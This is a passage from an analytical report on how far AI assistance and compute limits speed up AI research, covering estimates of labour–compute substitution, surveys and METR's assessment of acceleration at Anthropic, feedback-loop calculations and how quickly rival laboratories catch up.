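| Wage relative to that price | Rises 10-fold | Falls to 1/100 |
| σ | log 380 / log 10 = 2.58 | log 2.6 / log 100 = 0.21 |

The answer changes if only the unit of input changes, from compute to frontier experiments. The laboratory bought far more compute as it got cheaper, which suggests that compute was replacing labour. But frontier experiments became 100 times as expensive and the laboratory kept paying for them, which suggests that it had no good replacement.

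The data can't settle which unit is right. The series for research compute is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, because The Information, a news site, had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption itself keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted. Once it cancels, the estimate of σ depends only on whether companies employed fewer people when labour was relatively expensive. They didn't, but they were growing fast and had plenty of money, and the head counts include sales and administrative staff.

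The assumed ratio also gives estimates of research compute that are far too low. For OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, it implies about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, worth around $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. This error wouldn't affect σ if it were the same proportion every year, but it would if it grew over the decade, because the relative price of compute was also changing steadily.

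Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every variation they tried. That is true of the frontier model, where estimates range from −0.77 to 0.13, but the baseline estimate is less stable. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when they calculate the price of compute differently. An estimate of 0.89 would mean that labour and compute are mild complements.

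They also point out that if the baseline model were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed enormously. This would be strong evidence against the baseline if they had measured research compute independently. Since they calculated it from training compute, adding training compute was bound to absorb most of the variation. Their estimates should therefore barely change anyone's view of σ. The paper's more useful result is that how well researchers can substitute for compute depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models.

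This would matter most if AI systems did all the research on a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu show that an r above 1 would then keep progress accelerating only if σ is also above 1. If σ equals 1, r times labour's weight has to exceed 1, so a weight of one third would require an r above 3. If σ is below 1, progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

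### The case for weaker bottlenecks

Before this estimate existed, people borrowed values of σ from other industries. A common choice is 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated for American manufacturing. It implies that unlimited researchers could speed up software progress only five- or sixfold. Tom Davidson argues in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that the true limit is probably much higher.

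One reason is that the ratio of labour to capital in factory studies often varies only about twofold, while AI systems might raise research labour by several orders of magnitude. Another is that estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent production methods suited to the inputs they have. An AI laboratory with abundant labour and few chips might similarly switch to thousands of small, carefully designed experiments. Davidson thinks AI researchers could make that switch in days or weeks, which seems optimistic if the new methods themselves need testing.

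Factory studies also count workers without measuring how good they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a small team with excellent judgement may well save more compute than a large team of average researchers.

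Davidson's preferred range for σ, about 0.83 to 1, rests mostly on a thought experiment in which trillions of superintelligent researchers join a laboratory today. He finds it implausible that progress would be less than ten times as fast, and doubts that it would be less than thirty times as fast. He concedes that a sceptic can accept a lower limit, since nobody has observed anything like this.

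Other extreme cases test the formula itself. Imagine a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher. It is short of labour, so extra labour would speed up its research far more than extra compute would. Giving labour and compute equal weights there, with a σ of 0.7, would imply that hiring could speed up progress only fivefold, yet real laboratories are far more than five times as fast as one slow person. The error comes from the equal weights, so this case does not refute low values of σ. If both inputs matter equally today, the same formula implies that a company with a thousandth of today's labour would do research about 220 times more slowly, which is not unreasonable.

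The historical record is a harder test for low values of σ. Between 2012 and 2025, compute for AI experiments grew by perhaps eight orders of magnitude and research labour by perhaps four. If σ were 0.7 and laboratories had started by spending equally on both, compute's share of their spending should have fallen to about 2 per cent, but it is well over half. Strong complementarity between labour and raw compute is therefore hard to believe, even if those growth figures contain large errors.

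Labour and frontier experiments could still be complements despite this objection, because the number of such experiments a laboratory can run has not grown by anything like four orders of magnitude. Forethought replies that the number that could be run worldwide has fallen over ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet software progress did not slow down. This point is fair but not decisive, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and the measured rate of software progress is too uncertain to rule out a moderate slowdown.

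Better software may also relieve the bottleneck. When efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a fixed level of capability on the same chips. That helps if researchers can keep learning from models at that level. It helps much less if they must always test near the frontier, because the same improvement makes frontier models more capable, and researchers then have to experiment on more capable models too. So the disagreement is largely about how well small experiments predict what happens in large models.

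### Ideas developed with little compute

The amount of compute that past ideas needed provides some evidence. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they were based on. For each one, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. A modern H100 chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second.

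| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Cuts text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Processes all tokens at once | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales signals cheaply | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Moves data around the chip efficiently | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

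One H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed could complete all the Transformer experiments in the 2017 paper in a little over a day. The Transformer therefore fits poorly with Josephson's argument that the advances that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate, at least for finding them.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under strict limits on computing. About half used no more operations than the training of GPT-2, and about half needed hardware no faster than eight H100s. The two limits exclude different innovations. ZeRO, for example, needed almost no operations, because its developers could check it without training whole models, but it needed the speed of about 50 H100s.

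Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A count of innovations can't support such a strong conclusion, because it gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor refinement. The half of the innovations that a limit would have blocked might account for a tenth of the efficiency gains or nine tenths.

The papers also report mainly the experiments that worked. Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts, earlier research that an idea built on, and later tests at larger scale. Those later tests matter because he chose innovations that had already proved useful in large models. Researchers with limited computing power would have had many promising small-scale results and no way to tell which would work in large models. Barnett also had no data on the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out post-training.

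Other omissions make the totals too high rather than too low. Researchers ran these experiments when they had plenty of compute, and scarcity would have encouraged them to run smaller tests and stop sooner. So the totals could be above or below the compute each idea required.

Experiments are also using more computation. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. The cost of the experiments behind a typical published improvement therefore nearly doubled every year. This could mean that researchers increasingly need large experiments, or only that they had bigger machines to use. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation of this kind would take 10²⁴ operations, and many more innovations would exceed limits on computation that seem generous today.

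### What researchers say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. One question was how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each input, including research effort and computing power. This is close to the right question because it is about the effect of changing one input rather than that input's share of the credit.

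Some respondents answered 0 per cent and others 100 per cent, and both are odd. An answer of 0 per cent means that half of an input was wasted for ten years. An answer of 100 per cent means that progress would have stopped without that half, which no version of the CES formula allows. Halving both inputs halves research effort, so halving only one can't reduce it by more than half, even if σ is close to zero. These respondents may have been thinking about whether the input was necessary at all, or how much of the progress to credit to it.

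Even careful answers would be weak evidence about σ. A respondent who thinks that half the researchers would have made 30 per cent less progress is estimating the marginal effect of labour with compute unchanged. Estimating σ would also require asking how that loss would change if the laboratory had ten times the compute.

### Experiments that could settle it

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that these questions need controlled experiments, because company data are too poor to answer them. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each researcher improves a model. The main problem with company data is that laboratories buy more compute when they expect research to go well, and random assignment would remove that problem.

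Suppose a trial compares teams of one and four equally good researchers, and each team gets the same compute budget. With equal weights on researchers and compute, the larger teams should produce 2.25 times as much research if σ is 2 and 1.6 times as much if σ is 0.5. The trial could in principle detect this difference, but it would need many teams because the value of research ideas varies so much. It would also have to last long enough for teams to adapt to their budgets, or it would measure only the short-run σ.

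Ho and Whitfill also proposed testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and how much of software progress comes from data. Patel and Han have since run a small version of the data experiment, and Gundlach's scaling experiments bear on how well methods carry over. The experiment with randomised budgets seems not to have been run yet, but Whitfill and Wu say they intend to estimate σ with randomised trials.

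Outsiders can run such trials only on fairly small models. Testing whether an idea works at the frontier takes roughly as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could do it, and they have little commercial reason to publish the results. As a less expensive step, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to disclose how they divide R&D spending among people, data, experimental compute and running AI models for research. Several years of such figures would replace the assumed one-third ratio, though they would still come from companies that chose their own budgets.

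## Has AI assistance to researchers sped progress up?

AI companies have nearly run the missing experiment on themselves. Since early 2025, their researchers have handed more and more work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing a program. The number of staff and chips also kept growing, but the use of agents grew much faster. If a shortage of research labour was holding progress back, progress should have sped up.

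### How much more researchers get done

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The tools made the developers slower, but they didn't notice. By METR's estimate, they overestimated the benefit by 40 percentage points on average. A developer would make an error of that size by believing AI saved 20 per cent of the time on a job that took 20 per cent longer.

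METR later repeated the trial with newer models, which did speed developers up, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). But METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. Many participants also ran several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task is no longer a useful measure.

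Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. It asked separately about speed and value, because a researcher can use AI to build a data dashboard very quickly even if the dashboard matters little to the project. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For one wording, the median estimate of the increase in value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

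These are opinions from an unrepresentative group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

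The AI companies report bigger numbers. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them, including a Slack poll of Anthropic staff. A later set of polls appears in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

| What changed | Who measured it, and how | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of experienced developers, early 2025 | METR, randomised trial | Slower with AI |
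| Value of technical work, early 2026 | METR, survey of 349 people | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity at Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic, Slack poll of 130 staff | About 4 times |
| Productivity at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic staff, informal Slack polls | About 12 times |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic | About 8 times |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models, first half of 2026 | OpenAI | 100 times |

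The last two rows measure activity, which can grow without much effect on results. An agent can write long programs that nobody needs, and a company can run many agents because they are cheap. The polls at least cover results, but METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. This suggests that Claude now helps with more than writing code, though the comparison doesn't measure how much faster research goes.

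AI assistance almost certainly became useful to researchers between 2025 and 2026, though a twofold gain is easier to defend than a twelvefold one.

### How much acceleration to expect

Even a large rise in labour should produce a fairly modest acceleration. Suppose that labour has a weight of one third in research effort, as the companies' spending suggests, and that no work is duplicated. Quadrupling labour then multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.59, and software progress speeds up by the same factor. Suppose also that software normally supplies half the growth in capabilities, while training compute supplies the rest and keeps growing as before. Capabilities then improve 1 + 0.5 × 0.59, or about 1.29, times as fast.

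| Rise in effective labour | Pace of software progress | Pace of capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 times | 1.13 times |
| 4 times | 1.59 times | 1.29 times |
| 12 times | 2.29 times | 1.64 times |

In the second row of the table, the Epoch Capabilities Index would grow by about 18 points a year instead of 14. After six months the difference would be two points, which is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model's score. So the lack of a visible speed-up in public data by mid-2026 is very weak evidence that labour doesn't matter. Todd judged in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration, which roughly matches the table.

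### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The best evidence on results comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment, and its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, head count and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

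METR measured capabilities with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

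If that guess is right, AI assistance alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), slightly more than the figure in the bottom row of the table. Either Anthropic's researchers are about twelve times as productive, or, as seems more likely, the table understates how much extra labour speeds up progress. If software supplied all of the growth in capabilities rather than half, a fivefold rise in labour would be enough to produce this speedup.

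METR's main estimate is 1.9, but it got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices in the analysis, and only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Infobae reports that METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

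The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration, and the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9-fold.

Todd's suggestion that an unusually large increase in compute might explain Mythos looks less likely, since METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But faster growth in experimental compute or staff could also speed up software progress, and METR thinks that something other than AI assistance contributed in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure is METR's judgement about what remained by October 2026, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

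Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said the exact amount is hard to determine.

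Anthropic's own public estimates had been lower. In August it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's assessment. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

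These estimates agree fairly well, but they describe one company and draw on overlapping internal data. Based on them, some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but a factor of two is only a reasonable central guess.

### Does the speed-up extend beyond Anthropic?

Ramez Naam reads the evidence from OpenAI differently. In September 2026 he saw no sign of faster AI progress, and his later comparison of OpenAI's real research tasks with benchmark trends supports the same conclusion. He uses hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published comparable detail.

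Both accounts could be right. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, while Naam's data cover messy work inside a company. AI assistance probably helps most with problems where a program can quickly score each attempt. If so, benchmark scores could rise twice as fast without AI completing researchers' longer projects much more often.

Higher research spending could also explain faster progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Garicano and Imas also found that each further unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Their result is compatible with AI assistance being useful, but it means that a faster pace across the industry isn't enough to show that AI caused the speedup.

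### Why twelvefold help gives less than twofold progress

The simplest explanation is that AI's help is much less than twelvefold. METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, since staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. People also tend to judge AI by the tasks they now do with it, including many they would not have bothered with before.

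Work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the gain. In an invented example, coding and analysis take half of a researcher's week, and AI does them 12 times as fast. The researcher spends the other half waiting for experiments, reviewing results and deciding what to try next, and that time stays the same. Output rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85, times its original level. Even if AI did the first half instantly, output would only double. Researchers can get past this limit by changing how they work, for example by running more experiments in parallel, but then they need more chips and more time for review.

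METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It says it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the relevant analysis.

Delay probably accounts for part of the gap as well. A model's score in October depends on research that people did months earlier, with weaker assistants. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training its three newest internal models in July, August–September and September–October. Staff using the most capable internal model reported twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. The newer model can't have contributed much to its own development. If delay explains much of the gap, the pace should keep rising into 2027 even if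 AI assistants get no better. Overstated uplift gives no reason to expect such a rise.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep getting faster even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It is a more demanding standard than a one-time speedup, in which a company doubles its pace and then stays at the new pace.

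It requires a strong enough feedback loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better software. To measure the strength of the loop, they multiply three numbers:

loop strength = r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software progress).

Here r is the returns to research, the index is Epoch AI's, and the gains are in natural logarithms. Each round of improvement leads to a bigger one if the product is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1, in which case the acceleration fades.

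For r they use their estimate of 1, which assumes threefold software progress a year. For the last term they use 6.5, from a regression of index scores on training compute across models. This means that a model gains 6.5 points when effective compute rises 2.72-fold, or about 4.5 points when it doubles. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if each index point adds more than

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154,

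or about 15 per cent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain is the least certain of the three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Taking the fourfold gain from the April 2026 poll at face value, each point added

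ln 4 / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9 per cent. The strength of the loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, which is well short of 1. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

This verdict depends on the disputed rate of software progress. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, uses Anson Ho's estimate of 10 times a year instead of 3. That raises r from 1 to 2.10, and with nothing else changed,

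threshold = 1 / (2.10 × 6.5) = 0.073.

The threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent exceeds it, and the loop strength rises to 1.18. The same data on AI assistance therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

But the tenfold figure is close to the highest value consistent with the index. With the slope of 6.5, it implies that software alone added 6.5 × ln 10, or 15 points a year, which is the entire recent rise in the index and leaves nothing for training compute. The threefold figure implies about 7 points. If the true figure is between the two, so is the threshold, and 9 per cent could be above or below it. The slope may also be too high, because newer models have better software as well as more compute, and a lower slope would raise the threshold.

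The fourfold gain is also very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it covers only labour, not all research effort. The next table, which again goes beyond their paper, uses more cautious figures. Its second row uses the change in value that METR's survey found between March 2025 and March 2026, when the index rose by about 14 points.

| Assumed gain | Gain in effort per point | Loop strength if software improves 3-fold a year | Loop strength if software improves 10-fold a year |
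|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort rises 4-fold over 16 points | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Research effort rises from 1.3 to 2 times over 14 points | 3% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Labour rises 4-fold over 16 points, with a weight of one third | 3% | 0.19 | 0.39 |

With either of the lower gains, the loop is too weak to sustain itself even if software improves tenfold a year. Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which puts its strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale.

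Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain from spending. They multiply the share of the research budget that goes on running AI models by a figure for how much one index point is worth compared with running more copies of the same model. Older work suggests that this figure is between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach a gain of 0.154, a company would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, and if the figure is 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't be enough. We can't tell from OpenAI's 100-fold increase how close the company is to that level, but its share of research compute must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't have ended above 100.

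However, an average since February 2025 may hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is growing, because early language models added almost nothing to research however much they improved. The October polls suggest how fast this could change. A doubling of productivity would exceed the 15 per cent threshold if the newest internal model were less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. This calculation relies on the same weak polls and treats all work as labour, so it is only a reason to keep measuring. The evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that the loop was too weak to sustain itself, but the shortfall was too small to rule out a self-sustaining loop with later models.

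### Easy gains first

The calibration assumes that research by AI and research by people produce the same kind of progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) drops this assumption. It compares possible improvements to an algorithm to apples in an orchard, and an AI agent to a cheap robot that quickly picks all the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones for people.

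In their model, the share of apples left on the tree is

h × e^(−p × x − a × y) + (1 − h) × e^(−p × x),

where h is the share within the agent's reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p and a are the rates at which each finds apples. Only the low apples in the first term respond to spending on agents.

Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and pick ten times as fast as people for the same money (h = 0.4, p = 0.1 and a = 1, all invented values). People have already spent 10 units, which leaves 36.8 per cent of the apples unpicked.

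| Further spending | Apples left if it all goes on agents | Apples left if it all goes on people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 24.1% | 30.1% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 22.1% | 13.5% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but people have caught up after 5 units, and further spending on the same agents would never get below 22.1 per cent. The best plan is to spend about 1.8 units on agents and then return to people. From then on, people remove the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit as they did before, so the agents have moved the project forward once without making it faster.

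Two agents contribute less than two people would, because they pursue the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that in March 2026 agents could advance a well-studied optimisation problem by as much as a week of professional work, or a month on a more generous reading, before they got stuck.

The examples they collect mostly fit. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, let an agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed all of these, but they were adjustments to settings rather than new ideas. In a public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible, two of the AI-assisted entries saved about 1 per cent each, whereas Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, saved 21 per cent. Google's AlphaEvolve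 agent did better, speeding up an important piece of the code that trains Gemini by 23 per cent.

Even a large gain of that kind can have a small effect overall. As an invented example, suppose that two parts of a training run each use half of the compute, and agents cut the compute needed for one of them to a tenth. The total falls only from 100 units to 55. Cunningham and colleagues describe such cases as growth spurts, which end when the neglected part accounts for most of the compute or the improved part nears its limit. They expect the biggest gains where each test takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and the smallest where each test takes many, as in designing new architectures.

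The apple-picking model explains well what agents achieved on their own by early 2026, but it explains the speed-up at Anthropic less well. Cunningham and Shetty leave out the help that AI gives to people, who can still reach the high apples and may reach them sooner with an assistant. METR found that this help, rather than independent work by agents, was driving most of Anthropic's research.

Frequent new models could also make a series of one-off jumps look like steady acceleration. Each generation can reach somewhat higher apples, and each human discovery may put new apples within reach of agents, which Cunningham and Shetty mention but don't model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Noahpinion summarises, thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, where enormous persistence uncovers many easy results. If he is right, agents may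 have enough low apples to pick for a long time. In the apple-picking model, they could then sustain the acceleration without people, provided each doubling of the task length they can handle improves the next generation by more than one doubling.

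## How much sooner does one person's or one laboratory's work bring transformative AI?

AI assistants change the productivity of thousands of researchers at once, but one person joining or leaving the field barely changes its total effort. We have to specify the kind of contribution that person makes before we can estimate how much sooner it brings transformative AI.

The average contribution is total progress divided by the number of researchers. The marginal contribution is the progress that would be lost if one person left and everyone else carried on as before. This is usually smaller than the average, because the others would get that person's share of the chips and some of the work overlaps. The counterfactual contribution also accounts for how other people would react. The employer might hire someone else, or another group might publish the same idea a month later. A researcher can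 therefore produce important work and still make little difference to when transformative AI arrives.

### One researcher among 10,000

Suppose the field has 10,000 equally good researchers, transformative AI is five years away, and the elasticity of total progress to labour is 0.3 (all invented figures). One person is 0.01 per cent of the labour, so that person speeds up progress by 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.003 per cent. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and

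0.00003 × 43,800 hours = 1.3 hours.

Five years of work by one researcher bring transformative AI about 79 minutes sooner. If researchers get credit for all the progress, the average contribution is 4.4 hours per researcher.

An elasticity of 0.3 may be too high. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, and software supplies half of the growth in capabilities, the elasticity is about 0.17 and the estimate falls from 79 minutes to 44. Duplicated work would lower the elasticity further. Growth in the field also reduces the estimate, because a person's share of the research shrinks as others join. If the number of researchers doubled every year, the 79 minutes would become about 22.

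The table changes one assumption at a time, and its figures are also invented.

| Assumption | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Equal researchers | 79 minutes |
| The best 100 people do half of all the useful work, and this person is one of them | 2.7 days |
| The same, but this person is one of the other 9,900 | 40 minutes |
| Someone 90 per cent as good would have taken the job | 8 minutes |
| The work raises the whole field's spending by 0.1 per cent for five years, with an elasticity of 0.6 | 26 hours |

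The replacement row depends on where the replacement comes from. If a laboratory hires someone from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy, and the chain of vacancies continues until someone enters the field or a post stays empty. The field loses nearly a whole researcher if talented people are scarce, but if money for salaries is scarce, it loses only the difference in quality between the person who left and the newcomer who fills the last vacancy.

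By the same formula, if a laboratory with a tenth of the researchers closed and its staff left AI, the five years would stretch by just under two months. If half of the staff joined rivals, the delay would be less than one month. If progress were proportional to labour and chips together, and the laboratory's chips vanished as well, the delay would be nearly seven months, but in practice other companies would buy the chips. These estimates treat the field as a sum of separate efforts. Losing a laboratory that mostly repeats others' work would cause less delay, and losing one that others copy would cause more.

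### Would someone else have found it?

The case for replaceability is old in the sociology of science. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. He also argued that others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a group of people to do what one had done. This fits the unequal rows of the table, where a person can be replaceable in principle and still save a lot of time.

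Merton also warned that the lists record the people who solved a problem but usually leave out how many others tried and failed. So nobody knows how many researchers a problem needs before a solution within, say, five years becomes likely. He wrote that if a funder cut the number of teams to avoid duplication, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable" over that time.

Lists of famous cases also can't show how common independent discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

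Clancy turns these rates into a rough forecast. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is

0.98²⁰ = 67 per cent to 0.97²⁰ = 54 per cent.

Important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it goes undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12 per cent. These rates are guesses when applied to AI, where many well-funded teams work on the same benchmarks and much changes in a year. But Clancy's conclusion probably still applies that ideas have many potential discoverers if they look important in advance, and may have very few if they look important only in retrospect.

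### How quickly rivals catch up

AI companies catch up with one another quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba showed reasoning models less than three months later, according to *Uncomfortably close*, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek, which reportedly had 100 to 150 engineers, released the full R1 in January 2025, according to Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though R1 did not fully catch up. Open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

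SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new generation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows no such trend. It lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Private tests may show larger gaps, since *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

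Epoch AI's four-month figure measures only how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability. Epoch AI puts the gap in scores over the same months at 8 points on its capabilities index. At the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year, a follower would need about seven months to gain those 8 points.

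Short lags are weak evidence that no laboratory matters much to the timing, though they are often taken as proof. A rival catches up by copying the leader or by finding the method independently, whichever happens first. If the rival lacked only the idea, a four-month lag means that independent discovery would have taken at least four months, and it might have taken years. The lag does measure how long the leader keeps an advantage, but part of it comes from followers having fewer chips rather than lacking the idea.

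### A developer's own methods

A laboratory could have a more lasting effect if rivals never manage to copy its methods. Mertens and colleagues looked for such methods by estimating how well each developer's models score given their training compute and release period. Across 809 models, the developer's identity explains 14 per cent of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explains 32 per cent, and 47 per cent is left as unexplained differences between individual models. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. These advantages include better data and the use of larger models as teachers, so some of them depend on other companies' work. Even within one developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

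The differences are smaller at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. They measure scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
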